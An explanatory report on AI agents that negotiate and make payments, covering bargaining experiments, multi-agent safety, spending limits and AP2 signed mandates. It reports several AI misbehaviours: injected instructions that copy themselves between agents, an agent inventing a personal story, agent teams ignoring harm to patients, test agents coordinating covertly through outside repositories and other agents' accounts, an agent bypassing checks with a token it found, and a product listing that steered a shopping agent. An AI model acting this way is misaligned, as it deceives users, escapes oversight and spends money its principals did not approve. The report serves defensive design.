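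Liang and Xu tested three models each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. When the models bargained with copies of themselves, the weakest model from each company accepted a loss-making contract in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle models in 0.6%, and the flagships (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max) in none. When flagships from different companies bargained with each other, three of 1,440 negotiations ended in a loss-making contract, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller. The flagships almost never accepted such contracts, and all three already have successors.

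However, a deal that profited both sides was always available in Liang and Xu's experiment, so their results don't show how the newer models would respond when no deal is acceptable. Zhu and colleagues' lowest budget left no acceptable deal, which is a harder test of whether an agent will walk away.

The form of the limit also seems to matter. GPT-4o mini had the lowest rate of overspending in Zhu and colleagues' test, at 0.36%. In Liang and Xu's main experiment, it accepted a contract that lost money for the buyer in 33.9% of negotiations. The two tests differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that the first gave the buyer its limit as a number, while the second required the buyer to calculate it. It is probably safer for ordinary software to calculate the most the firm should pay and reject anything above it. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check of this kind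 for weaker models.

### A worse deal that nobody notices

Two agents can both respect their limits and still divide the gains from a deal unevenly. In Liang and Xu's self-play negotiations, the buyer captured 37.9% of the joint gain when both sides ran on GPT-5.2, but 91.4% when both ran on Qwen3-Max. Against the other companies' flagship models, Qwen3-Max kept 27.3% as a seller, while Gemini 3 Pro kept 47.9%. The price a firm pays may therefore depend partly on which models the two sides use.

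Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real people and possessions. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then traded on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without consulting anyone first, and the employees later exchanged the goods.

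Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, though only one version led to real exchanges. In two versions, everyone's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. For the same item, an Opus seller earned $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was.

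The people with Haiku did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. Someone who buys a used bike once has little to compare the price with. People may therefore fail to catch deals that don't match their intent, as they usually would.

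The agents also made stranger mistakes. One bought its user a snowboard identical to one the user already owned, which was within budget but probably not what most people would want. Another, while arranging for its user to spend a day with a colleague's dog, said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects the model made this up while acting as if it were a person. If the firm's agent invented a rival quote to get a discount, the firm might be responsible for the lie.

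The market was an easy test because the volunteers worked together, the goods were cheap and nobody tried to cheat. Anthropic says in a footnote that it does not think agents should work this way in the real world.

### How a bad instruction can spread

Prompt injection usually involves an attacker and one agent, but when agents message one another, a compromised agent can pass the attack on. Mao and colleagues describe an experiment in which the injected text included an instruction for each agent to copy that text into its outgoing messages. The text spread from a single entry point through a network of agents.

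A simple model from epidemiology shows when this becomes serious. Suppose each compromised agent writes to *k* new agents, and a share *p* of them obey the instruction and pass it on. The average number of new victims per compromised agent is

*R* = *k* × *p*

If each compromised agent sends the instruction to 20 others and 10% obey, it compromises two more on average, so *R* is 2. After five rounds, 63 agents have obeyed the instruction, including the first. A filter can stop the outbreak without catching every message. If it cuts the share that obey to 4%, *R* falls to 0.8 and the outbreak dies out after reaching five agents on average.

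This calculation assumes that agents respond independently, but copies of the same model share weaknesses, so *p* could be close to zero for most attacks and very high for a few. An average across many attacks would hide those few.

An agent's memory can keep an attack going after the conversation ends. If the firm's agent saves a supplier's message as a note about how to pay that supplier, it may follow the note weeks later, when the attacker is no longer involved. Mao and colleagues recommend labelling each message with its origin, cleaning text from other agents more strictly, and limiting which sources can write to an agent's long-term memory. The label has to stay with the message at each handover, or an agent may mistake the supplier's words for advice from one of the firm's own agents.

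The experiment is evidence that instructions can spread between agents. Mao and colleagues infer that these instructions could trigger unauthorised payments across many firms, which requires only that some of the infected agents can make payments.

Bad behaviour may also spread between agents without an attacker. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* includes an example from a 2026 OpenAI talk. An agent carrying out a real cyberattack reasoned that it should continue because other agents were doing the same. A payment agent that sees others skipping a check might reason similarly, though the example did not involve payments.

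### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

A firm might use several of its own agents, with one choosing the supplier, another negotiating and a third paying. This resembles separation of duties, but it can leave nobody responsible for the result. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 12 tasks, teams of agents got more done than single agents but behaved less ethically. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then looked for the cause.

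In their main test, Srinivasan and colleagues had agents build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. The agents could not meet both targets, so they had to choose between them. The test compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager split the work among eight programmers. Every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model.

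The teams' programs usually missed more patients than a single agent's did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and only about one point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, three points, when the task was to recommend news articles while avoiding misinformation. A firm therefore cannot predict from tests of one agent how a team will behave.

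Much of the problem on the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency because others are present. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program. When they noticed that it would harm patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Across all five models, the gap between teams and single agents averaged 24.1 points, but it fell to 3.9 points when Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

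This explanation has some weaknesses. A language model labelled these behaviours with access to each run's outcome, which might have influenced the labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the news task, the same behaviours helped explain the gap for only one of the five models.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped a little with the two most capable models. The best results came from appointing a safety lead, an agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any part of it, and from having the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. On the sepsis task, the safety lead alone raised the share of cases caught by 26.4 percentage points compared with an ordinary team, the written requirements alone by 15.2, and the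 two together by 31.8.

These tasks did not involve payments, so applying the results to the firm requires some caution. The firm's natural equivalent of the safety lead would be one agent that checks whether a purchase makes sense, from the original request to the final payment. But if this agent could also change any part of the purchase, as the safety lead could change any part of the program, it would undo the separation of duties. A better design might let it see everything and stop a payment, but not create or alter one. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test whether a lead with these limited powers would work as well.

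### Authority along a chain of agents

The agents that handle a purchase may belong to different companies. Anita Srinivasan (2026), writing for a law journal's blog, describes systems in which one agent breaks a request into parts and delegates them to specialised agents, often from other companies. She argues that emerging liability rules still assume a single agent.

Each time one agent hands a task to another, part of the original instruction can be lost. Suppose the firm tells its agent to buy 40 boxes of recycled paper for no more than £1,000, from a supplier it has used before. The agent passes the order to another company's purchasing agent but leaves out the condition about the supplier. That agent finds a new supplier and tells a payment agent to pay the new supplier's £980 invoice. The payment agent does exactly what it was told, and the price is within the limit, but the purchase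 breaks the firm's original instruction. If each handover preserved every condition 95% of the time, all of them would survive four handovers only about 81% of the time.

The bank cannot see this loss, and a valid sign-in is even less informative when agents direct other agents. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, note that an agent may sign in once, carry out thousands of actions, direct other agents and work for several clients. The account behind a payment then does not show which client wanted it or which agent decided to make it.

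A purchasing agent that works for both the firm and a competitor could also charge an order to the wrong account, or reveal one client's budget while bargaining for the other. Proving every agent's identity would help investigators, but it would not restore a condition that an earlier agent had left out of the instruction. Whoever checks the payment needs the original instruction or a reliable copy of its limits.

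### Collusion that each payment conceals

Suppose the firm's agent asks three suppliers to quote for paper and receives prices of £1,150, £1,180 and £1,200. It chooses the cheapest, which is within a £1,200 limit, and pays, and the paper arrives on time. If the suppliers' agents agreed beforehand to quote well above the usual £940, the firm has overpaid by £210, even though the payment is authorised, the amount matches the invoice, and the supplier is genuine.

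Checking this payment alone cannot reveal the collusion, because the £1,150 order would look the same if paper had become scarce and each supplier had raised its price independently. Detecting collusion requires evidence of how the suppliers set their prices, either from many quotes or from messages between them.

Checks on individual agents have a similar weakness. Ten agents that may each spend £1,000 can together pay a £9,400 invoice that none could pay alone. A dishonest seller can also create many buying agents, have them purchase its own goods and use the sales to build a false reputation. Each payment is real, so the fraud becomes visible only when somebody links the buyers to the seller. The same weakness affects deals in which a third agent confirms delivery before the money is released, since the seller might bribe that agent.

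Some evidence suggests that language-model agents can collude. Bansal and colleagues cite studies that demonstrated collusion, including 2024 experiments by Gonczarowski, Shorrer and Fish. Agents have also coordinated in ways their testers did not arrange. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the UK AI Security Institute found that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs, and that some used accounts other agents had created. These were cybersecurity tests, but they suggest that watching only the official message channel may not be enough to detect coordination.

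There is much less evidence of collusion in real markets where agents trade. Mao and colleagues argue that agents could manipulate prices together, and that agreements made in ordinary language would be harder to detect than coordination between conventional trading programs. Agents could also collude to release money from escrow, which holds a payment until the seller meets agreed conditions, but Mao and colleagues class this among the more speculative attacks in their survey.

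Agents could cause similar harm without any agreement. If thousands of firms use the same model and it reacts to a rumour of a paper shortage by ordering early, their combined orders could push up the price. Mao and colleagues note that limits on each agent cannot prevent this, because every order may be within its limit. They suggest pausing trading across the market and requiring large groups of agents to use a variety of models.

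A marketplace or payment company can spot these patterns more easily than the firm can, because it sees many buyers and sellers. It would still have to distinguish collusion from ordinary competition. Suppliers that buy from the same mill may raise their prices on the same day, and agents running on the same model may choose similar prices without exchanging messages.

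## How much loss can spending limits and narrow permissions prevent?

A firm can't guarantee that its agent will never misread an invoice or fall for a sales pitch, but it can set a spending limit that caps how much money the agent could send by mistake. A program compares the amount, payee and date of each payment with fixed numbers and lists, and refuses any payment that doesn't fit. Nobody has to judge whether the purchase makes sense, and the program applies the same test to the 400th payment of the day as to the first.

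A limit on total spending contains losses best, provided that something outside the agent enforces it and keeps a single running total. The more familiar limit on each payment is much less effective when the agent makes many payments.

| Limit | Example for the firm | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Per payment | Nothing above £1,000 | Many payments of £1,000 |
| Per period | £2,000 a day | The same loss again tomorrow |
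| Total budget | £5,000, then stop | The loss of the whole £5,000 |
| Approved payees | Three named suppliers | A wrong or overpriced order from one of them |
| Category | Stationery shops only | A gift card from a stationery shop |
| Expiry | Permission ends on Friday | Anything before Friday |
| Revocation | The manager cancels the permission | Anything before the manager notices a problem |

A list of approved payees limits who can receive money more than it limits how much can be lost. It still helps, because a regular supplier is more likely than a stranger to return an overpayment.

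Category limits on cards are imprecise because card networks classify the shop rather than the goods. They are also easy to set up wrongly. According to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, a guide for businesses that issue cards through the company, a spending limit on one category does not restrict spending in the others. A firm whose only control was a £1,000 monthly cap on stationery would still let its agent buy flights.

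### The most a fault can cost

Suppose the agent begins paying false invoices and nobody notices for *d* days. If it makes *n* payments a day of at most *c* each, and has a total budget of *B*, then

largest loss = the smaller of *c* × *n* × *d* and *B*

If an agent makes 20 payments a day, each capped at £1,000, and nobody notices a problem for three days, the loss can reach £60,000. A total budget of £5,000 limits the loss to £5,000, even if nobody notices for a month. Without that budget, the possible loss grows with the agent's speed. At 400 payments a day, the same £1,000 cap could allow a loss of £1.2 million in three days.

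A cap on each payment still helps against a single enormous mistake. A $500 cap on each transfer would have stopped Lobstar Wilde from giving away its whole token balance.

The £1,000 cap fails when the agent, or whoever is manipulating it, splits a large payment into small ones. It would block a false invoice for £9,400 but not ten invoices for £940. A limit of £2,000 a day would let through two of these a day, so paying all ten would take five days. This gives the bookkeeper time to notice but doesn't stop the loss. The £5,000 total limit would allow five payments and block the sixth.

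The loss a period limit allows also depends on when the period starts. Stripe's daily limits reset at midnight UTC, while the card company Lithic counts spending over the previous 24 hours, according to Lithic's *Spend Limits*. A 72-hour fault that begins at noon on Monday spans four calendar days, so a £2,000 daily limit that resets at midnight allows a loss of £8,000. A £2,000 limit on spending over the previous 24 hours allows £6,000.

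### Instructions, software, cards and blockchains

A spending limit is weakest when the firm writes it into the agent's instructions, such as "never spend more than £5,000", because the model reads it as text alongside invoices and sales messages that may contradict it. The agent can also lose count of its spending or simply overspend, as some models did in the bargaining tests by Zhu, Sun and colleagues. *Agent Contracts* (2026), which proposes formal resource limits for agents, treats budgets in prompts as a best-effort measure and relies on outside software to halt an agent that exceeds them.

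*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) tested coding agents to separate the effect of telling an agent about a limit from the effect of enforcing it. The limit was on tokens, the units of text that a model processes. When software enforced the cap, a sentence stating the budget helped no more than a sentence with no content. Without an enforced cap, agents that were told their budget used modestly fewer tokens. The experiment didn't involve money, but it suggests that telling an agent its budget adds little once software enforces it.

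Software around the agent can check each payment before sending it. This works better for purchases with a known price than for computing costs, which may not be known until the work is done. But the check covers only payments that pass through that software. The agent at PocketOS caused its damage with a token it had found elsewhere, and a payment agent that found a second bank login could bypass the check in the same way.

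A card company can refuse a payment whichever program requests it. However, card limits are less exact than they appear:

- Stripe adds up spending on a best-effort basis, with a delay of up to 30 seconds. In the worst case, an agent that paid £940 every second could send about £28,200 before the total caught up.
- The final charge can exceed the amount the card company approved. Airwallex's *Handle Overcaptures* gives a margin of up to 15% for many online purchases, so a payment approved at £1,000 could end up costing £1,150.
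- Lithic cannot use spending limits to block a charge that a merchant submits without first asking for approval.
- Switching off a card does not stop the final charge for a purchase it has already approved. Stripe's *Issuing transactions* notes that this charge usually arrives within 24 hours, but hotels, airlines and car-rental companies have up to 31 days.

A firm should therefore set a card's limit somewhat below the amount it can afford to lose.

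Some blockchains let the account owner write a spending limit into the account's rules, so the network rejects any transaction that exceeds it. No separate charge follows that could exceed the approved amount, but a mistake in the rules can let through transactions the owner meant to block.

The agent must not be able to change or get around its spending limit, wherever that limit is enforced. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* explains that a business can let an agent create cardholders and cards. An agent with that power could escape the limit on one card by issuing itself another. Stripe's default is $500 a day for a card with no other limit, so ten new cards would let the agent spend $5,000 a day.

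### One budget, several counts

A total budget works only if every payment counts towards the same total. Suppose an agent has a £5,000 budget, and ten verifiers (the programs that check payments against the firm's permission) each keep a separate record of what has been spent. Each will approve £5,000, so the agent can spend £50,000 without any of them detecting a breach. With *k* separate records of a budget *B*, the real limit is *k* × *B*. A firm can create this problem by accident if it gives its agent two cards and a bank login, each with its own £5,000 limit. As a partial remedy, Stripe offers a spending limit that covers all of a cardholder's cards.

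Even a single total can fail when two payments arrive together. If £1,000 remains, two verifiers may both read that balance and each approve a £940 payment. The usual solution is to reserve the money before approving the payment. In a worked example in *Provable Authority* (2026), a ledger sets aside $3,800 for an invoice before the agent receives one-time permission to pay it. The ledger handles competing requests one at a time. Google's Agent Payments Protocol needs a similar running total, because a standing permission remains usable only while its cumulative limits have not been exceeded, as *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) explains.

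Lost messages can also let agents spend more than their budget. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a coordinator that is allowed to make two payments and assigns one each to workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its payment too, but the reply gets lost, so the coordinator assumes that A failed and returns A's allowance to the pool. B then uses it to make another payment. When A's original payment completes, the workers have made three payments, although only two were allowed.

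Zhu and Wang's remedy is to keep charging an uncertain payment to the budget until reliable evidence shows whether it happened. At every moment, the ledger must satisfy

budget issued = available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off

where money "in transit" is moving from one agent's budget to another's. An unconfirmed payment of £940 therefore ties up £940, however long the confirmation takes.

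Zhu and Wang also show that agents that lose contact with one another can all keep paying safely only if each already has its own share of the budget. Ten agents with £500 each cannot spend more than £5,000 in total, but one may run out of money while another has plenty. They proved these properties mathematically and tested them with simulated crashes, assuming that every payment passes through a gateway that enforces the rules.

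### Smaller permissions for helpers

An agent that delegates part of a job to a helper should grant only the permissions that part requires. Computer scientists have long built systems around capabilities, unforgeable tokens that carry the right to perform particular actions. Macaroons, a token format that Google researchers published in 2014, let any holder add conditions to a token but not remove them.

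For example, the firm's agent might hold a macaroon from the bank that allows it to spend up to £5,000 on office supplies this month. It asks a helper to buy printer toner and adds two conditions, "at most £300" and "today only". The token carries a signature *s*, and the agent computes a new one:

*s*′ = *f*(*s*, "at most £300, today only")

where *f* is the same kind of keyed function that banks use to tie a code to a payment. The agent gives the helper the conditions and *s*′, but keeps *s*. The bank made the original signature with its own secret key, so it can repeat each calculation and check each condition. The helper could add another condition, such as a named shop, but removing the £300 limit would require *s*, which it cannot work out from *s*′. If hidden text in a toner listing then takes over the helper, the attacker gains a £300 permission instead of a £5,000 one.

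*Bounded Agents* (2026) extends this idea to longer chains of agents. At each handover, the next agent may do only what both the previous agent's permission and its own role allow, and budget ceilings can fall but not rise.

But giving each helper a smaller limit doesn't cap the total. The firm's agent could give 20 helpers a limit of £300 each, letting them spend £6,000 together, £1,000 more than the agent's own limit. *AIP* (2026), a proposed protocol for passing permissions between agents, has this gap by design, because it limits the spending on each token and relies on the surrounding software to add up the total.

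The alternative is to move the money between budgets. In *Concordat* (2026), a system for structuring agents' work, a helper's allowance comes out of the budget of the agent that hired it, so a £300 allowance reduces a £5,000 budget to £4,700. An early version accepted negative allowances, so hiring a helper with an allowance of −£300 would have raised that budget to £5,300. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol, also reserves each helper's limit from the budget above it, and requires a person to sign the permission for every new helper.

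### Card tokens and session budgets

Payment companies already offer several narrow permissions for agents. Stripe issues virtual cards that stop working after one use, so a thief can't use a number stolen after that. It also offers the shared payment token, which Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes as a limited reference to a stored payment method. The token works for one seller, up to a maximum amount and until an expiry date, and the agent can revoke it earlier. The seller never sees the card number.

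The agent sets the token's maximum charge to match the price of the transaction. The token therefore stops the seller from charging £9,400 for a £940 order, but it does not stop the agent from agreeing to pay £9,400. Protecting against the agent's own mistakes requires a separate limit on the card behind the token.

The tokens that Visa and Mastercard provide for agents work at any seller that accepts agent payments, according to American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce*. Mastercard says its version supports programmable controls on each transaction. For an agent that compares many shops, these tokens are more convenient than tokens tied to one seller, but they can also be used in more places if stolen or misused.

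Link, Stripe's digital wallet, has a stricter arrangement for consumers. The agent requests a specific amount for a specific seller, the user approves it, and Link returns a credential that works once. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* also lists limits per transaction, per day and per 30 days, and the agent needs new approval to raise an amount. Stripe planned to let people set spending limits and choose when agents could act without further approval when it announced the service in *Giving agents the ability to pay*. In November 2026, Link still required a fingerprint, face scan or passkey for every purchase.

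That would be impractical for an agent that buys data or computing for less than a penny at a time. The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), an open standard from Stripe and the payments blockchain Tempo, handles such purchases with a session. In an example from MPP's *Sessions*, an agent deposits 10 units of a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to hold a steady value, to buy text from a language model at 0.000025 units per token. The deposit covers 400,000 tokens.

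As the service arrives, the agent signs a series of vouchers, each for the total owed so far. If it signs vouchers for 1, 2 and 3 units, the seller can collect 3, not 6, so presenting an old voucher again gains nothing. When the session closes, the agent gets the unspent deposit back.

The deposit caps what one seller can take, but not the agent's total spending. Each session has one payer and one seller, so 50 sessions with 10-unit deposits could commit 500 units. Software that controls a session directly can also add to its deposit. The firm therefore still needs a limit on the account that funds the sessions. Sellers have a shared-count problem too. If a seller's servers keep separate records of the vouchers they have accepted, two servers could supply service against the same voucher, so MPP requires a shared record with atomic updates.

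### Limits on blockchain accounts

On Tempo, the account owner can create a limited key for an agent. Under Tempo's *Account Keychain Precompile*, each key can have an expiry date, a list of permitted recipients and a spending cap, which can be a single total or renew at fixed intervals. Tempo added the renewing cap later, after the proposal *TIP-1011* argued that one-time caps could not handle subscriptions, payroll or agents' regular budgets. A limited key cannot create other keys or raise its own cap, and once the owner revokes a key, nobody can authorise it again on that account.

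The spending cap applies to each currency token separately, so a key with a limit of 1,000 on each of three dollar stablecoins can spend $3,000. The cap doesn't cover transfers of a blockchain's native currency or calls to transferFrom(), a function that moves tokens under an earlier approval. The owner can also create an administrator key, which has no spending limit. If the agent can access that key, the limited key offers no protection.

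Other blockchains place the limit in contracts that restrict which functions an agent may use, token allowances that cap how much an approved spender may take, or programmable wallets that check every operation, according to *SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026). Programmable wallets can apply the widest range of rules, including limits on an agent's cumulative spending and on how often it pays.

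ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard for agents, contains no spending limits, although Mao and colleagues describe it as a source of on-chain limits. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) defines three registries, which hold agents' identities, feedback about them and independent checks of their work, and it leaves payments outside its scope. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same three registries. An agent's registration under the standard may help a counterparty decide whether to trust it.

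### The price of a tight limit

The £5,000 budget would need frequent renewal in normal use. If the agent makes 20 payments a day averaging £150, it spends £3,000 a day and exhausts the budget on the second day. The manager would have to renew it about 13 times over 22 working days. A £20,000 budget would need only three or four renewals, but a fault could cost £20,000 before the agent had to stop.

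Renewals also weaken the guarantee. If the software renews the budget automatically when it runs out, the largest possible loss in the three-day example returns to £60,000. The £5,000 limit holds only if somebody checks what the agent bought before releasing the next £5,000. That check is still more realistic than approving 440 payments one by one, because people quickly stop reading individual requests.

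Mao and colleagues describe the same dilemma, in which loose limits permit large unauthorised payments and strict ones obstruct legitimate work. The coding experiment gives some idea of how much strict limits can obstruct work. Enforcing a cap cut the computing tokens used per solved task from 13,720 to 1,179, but the share of tasks solved fell by 20 percentage points. A purchasing agent may not face the same trade-off, but a spending limit that leaves a firm without paper also causes a loss.

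Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, argues that the aim should be to expand the range of actions people can safely delegate, rather than to give agents as much freedom as possible. The firm could apply this by dividing its existing £5,000 budget by risk, with £4,000 for its three regular suppliers and £1,000 for everyone else. It could then lose at most £1,000 to a false invoice from a stranger, and routine orders could continue after that smaller budget ran out.

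### Losses within the limits

A limit that protects one firm may do little against a fraud that targets many. If the same hidden instruction leads the agents of 5,000 firms to send £940 each to a criminal, the total loss is £4.7 million. Every payment is below £1,000, and no firm comes near its £5,000 budget. A fraudster who knows the common limits can choose an amount below them.

The agent can also spend a permitted amount on the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues list misuse under valid authorisation among the main unsolved problems of agent payments. Link tells users that they approve only the proposed amount and are responsible for the purchase even if the agent accidentally buys a different product from the one it first showed them. If the firm's agent orders £940 of toner from its usual supplier when the office needed paper, the order meets the limits on amount, payee, category and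 date. Catching that mistake requires a permission that specifies 40 boxes of paper, and someone able to compare it with the order.

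## Do signed mandates prove that the user wanted the purchase?

A mandate is a digitally signed statement of what an agent may buy or pay. It can name the goods as well as the amount, so it can distinguish £940 of toner from £940 of paper, which a spending limit can't do. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open scheme for creating and checking mandates. Google introduced it in September 2025, and version 0.2, released in April 2026, added support for purchases that an agent completes while the user is away.

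A valid mandate is good evidence that somebody approved certain terms and that the purchase met them, but it is weaker evidence that the user wanted the purchase. The agent drafts the terms, the user may approve them without reading closely, and the agent then chooses among all the purchases those terms allow.

### Five roles, and a screen without a language model

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles:

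- The shopping agent finds products, fills the basket and carries out the purchase.
- The merchant sells the goods and checks that the agent may buy them.
- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment details and releases them for a particular purchase.
- The merchant's payment processor takes the payment.
- The trusted surface is a screen that shows the user the terms and collects approval, for instance by fingerprint.

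One company may fill several roles. A shop can process its own payments, and the company behind the agent can also supply the wallet and the trusted surface.

AP2 expects the shopping agent to run on a language model, and it allows the merchant, the processor and the credential provider to use one. The trusted surface must display and sign the terms through ordinary software, without a language model. Ordinary software must also carry out every check on a mandate, even at a merchant whose sales agent is a language model.

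AP2 allows two ways to sign a mandate. In the first, an outside issuer gives the user a digital credential, and the trusted surface signs with that credential's key. In the second, the company that provides the agent signs after its own trusted surface has collected the user's approval. The second is simpler to set up, but everyone who relies on the mandate has to trust the company's claim that the user approved it.

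### A purchase with the user present

Suppose the manager asks the agent for 40 boxes of paper and stays at the desk.

1. The agent finds the paper and asks to check out. The supplier's software returns a signed basket that lists 40 boxes for £940.
2. The agent picks one of the cards that the credential provider offers and drafts two mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers the goods, and the Payment Mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card. Both are "closed", which means that they apply to this purchase only.
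3. The trusted surface shows the terms to the manager, who approves them with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs both mandates.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a token for this payment.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the supplier. The supplier compares the mandate with its basket and asks the processor to take the payment.
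6. The processor checks that the token belongs to this basket and takes the £940. It signs a Payment Receipt, and the supplier signs a Checkout Receipt.

A hash ties the payment to the basket. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find a second document that gives the same string. Both closed mandates contain

*h* = *H*(signed basket)

where *H* is the hash function. If the supplier raises the price to £1,040 after the manager's approval, the new basket produces a different *h*, and the mandates no longer match it. A thief who copies the Payment Mandate cannot attach it to another order for the same reason. The hash therefore protects the goods as well as the amount and the payee, which banks' dynamic linking already covers.

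It also lets the payment companies confirm that the basket is unchanged without seeing what is in it. AP2 requires the merchant's signature on the basket to include a random element, because otherwise a company could hash likely baskets until it found a match.

Each receipt contains the hash of the mandate that the supplier or processor accepted or refused, so the firm can later show which permission led to which order.

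### A purchase with the user absent

If the manager will be away all week, the agent drafts "open" mandates, which set conditions instead of naming one purchase. The manager approves them on the trusted surface before leaving.

| Condition | Example for the firm | Mandate | Who normally checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | 40 boxes, of either of two product numbers | Checkout | The supplier |
| Seller | One of three named suppliers | Both | The supplier and the credential provider |
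| Amount | No more than £1,000 | Payment | The credential provider |
| Card | The firm's purchasing card | Payment | The credential provider |
| Date of payment | Monday to Friday | Payment | The credential provider |

The open mandates also contain the agent's public key. The agent holds the matching private key, so nobody else can use the mandates. When the agent finds the paper for £940, it obtains a signed basket as before, drafts closed mandates for that basket and signs them itself. It then sends the open and closed mandates together. The supplier and the credential provider each check that the open mandate carries a valid approval, that the named agent signed the closed one, and that the purchase meets every condition. They must refuse the purchase if they don't recognise a condition, and either can ask for the user's direct approval.

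AP2 includes a sample of this kind, in which an agent buys one pair of $199 trainers under a $200 ceiling. The open mandates expire after an hour. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task.

The condition on goods requires quantities to match exactly and allows nothing else in the basket. This prevents the agent from ordering 400 boxes or adding a gift card, and it would also block an order for toner.

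But the condition relies on product numbers. If the manager asks for "decent recycled paper", the agent has to turn that into a list of products, and the manager has to notice if the list is wrong. Developers may define new types of condition, but these work only with merchants and payment companies that support them.

A second weakness is that the supplier checks whether its own sale meets the condition on goods. The credential provider and the processor normally see only the hash of the basket. A dishonest supplier could sign a basket of toner, ignore that it doesn't meet the condition, and request £940. The payment companies would find a matching hash and an amount below £1,000. The Checkout Mandate would help the firm dispute the sale, but it wouldn't stop the payment.

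Separating the two mandates does help when the agent bargains. The £1,000 ceiling is in the Payment Mandate, which is meant for the payment companies, so the supplier need not learn how much the firm is willing to pay. A supplier that processes its own payments could still see the ceiling.

Open mandates can also remain valid after the user stops wanting the purchase. If the manager finds a cupboard full of paper on Wednesday, the mandates approved on Monday still apply until they expire. AP2 recommends that the agent give users a way to manage active mandates, but it doesn't list checking for cancellation among the steps for merchants and credential providers. AP2 also doesn't cover how one shopping agent passes mandates to another, so it does little to preserve the firm's conditions along a chain of agents from different companies.

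### Verifiable Intent and the search for a standard

Mastercard developed a related framework, Verifiable Intent, with Google. According to Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance (the industry body behind passkeys), AP2 defines how users grant permission and how companies pass it on, while Verifiable Intent turns that permission into evidence that others can check. The framework links the user to a cryptographic key, records the limits on the agent, and shows each company only the part of the record it needs. It works with AP2 but doesn't depend on it, so a bank could check the same kind of evidence for a purchase made through another protocol.

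The framework provides evidence about "what the user actually approved", in Kaushik's words. This doesn't prove that the user wanted the purchase, because people sometimes approve things they don't want. The framework's name therefore overstates what it can provide.

Neither scheme is a finished industry standard. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that Google had contributed AP2 and Mastercard had contributed Verifiable Intent to its work on payments by agents. The alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes the two contributions as a foundation that its payments group, chaired by members from Visa and Mastercard, will evaluate and develop further. In September, the alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, was still writing about "the work ahead" in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026).

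Card companies are working on a second route. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, has published a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that the framework would let the companies involved in a card payment see what the consumer had authorised. Merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange this information today.

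Full mandates appear to be rarely used. *Beyond the Mandate* built its own test system because it found no complete public deployment of AP2. Most agent orders on Forter's network now go through shops' ordinary web pages, where mandates probably play no part.

### A valid mandate for the wrong shoes

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) tested whether a dishonest seller could influence a purchase before anyone signed a mandate. They built a shopping system on an earlier version of AP2, with the user present. Its four agents acted for the shopper, the merchant, the payment processor and the credential provider, and all ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In every trial, the user asked for outdoor basketball shoes.

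In the attack, a planted product's description contained an instruction addressed to the agent. That product came first in all 10 trials with the instruction, while no irrelevant product came first in any of the 10 trials without it. The ranking clearly contradicted the user's request in six of the trials with the instruction, and the product partly fitted the request in the other four.

In another 10 trials, a malicious user tried to get other customers' information by claiming to be someone else. The system disclosed another user's data in two trials and started looking for it in three more. This was a failure of access control, which mandates don't address. Version 0.2 requires ordinary software to carry out each role's checks, so a credential provider that followed it should not let a model decide whether to release the data.

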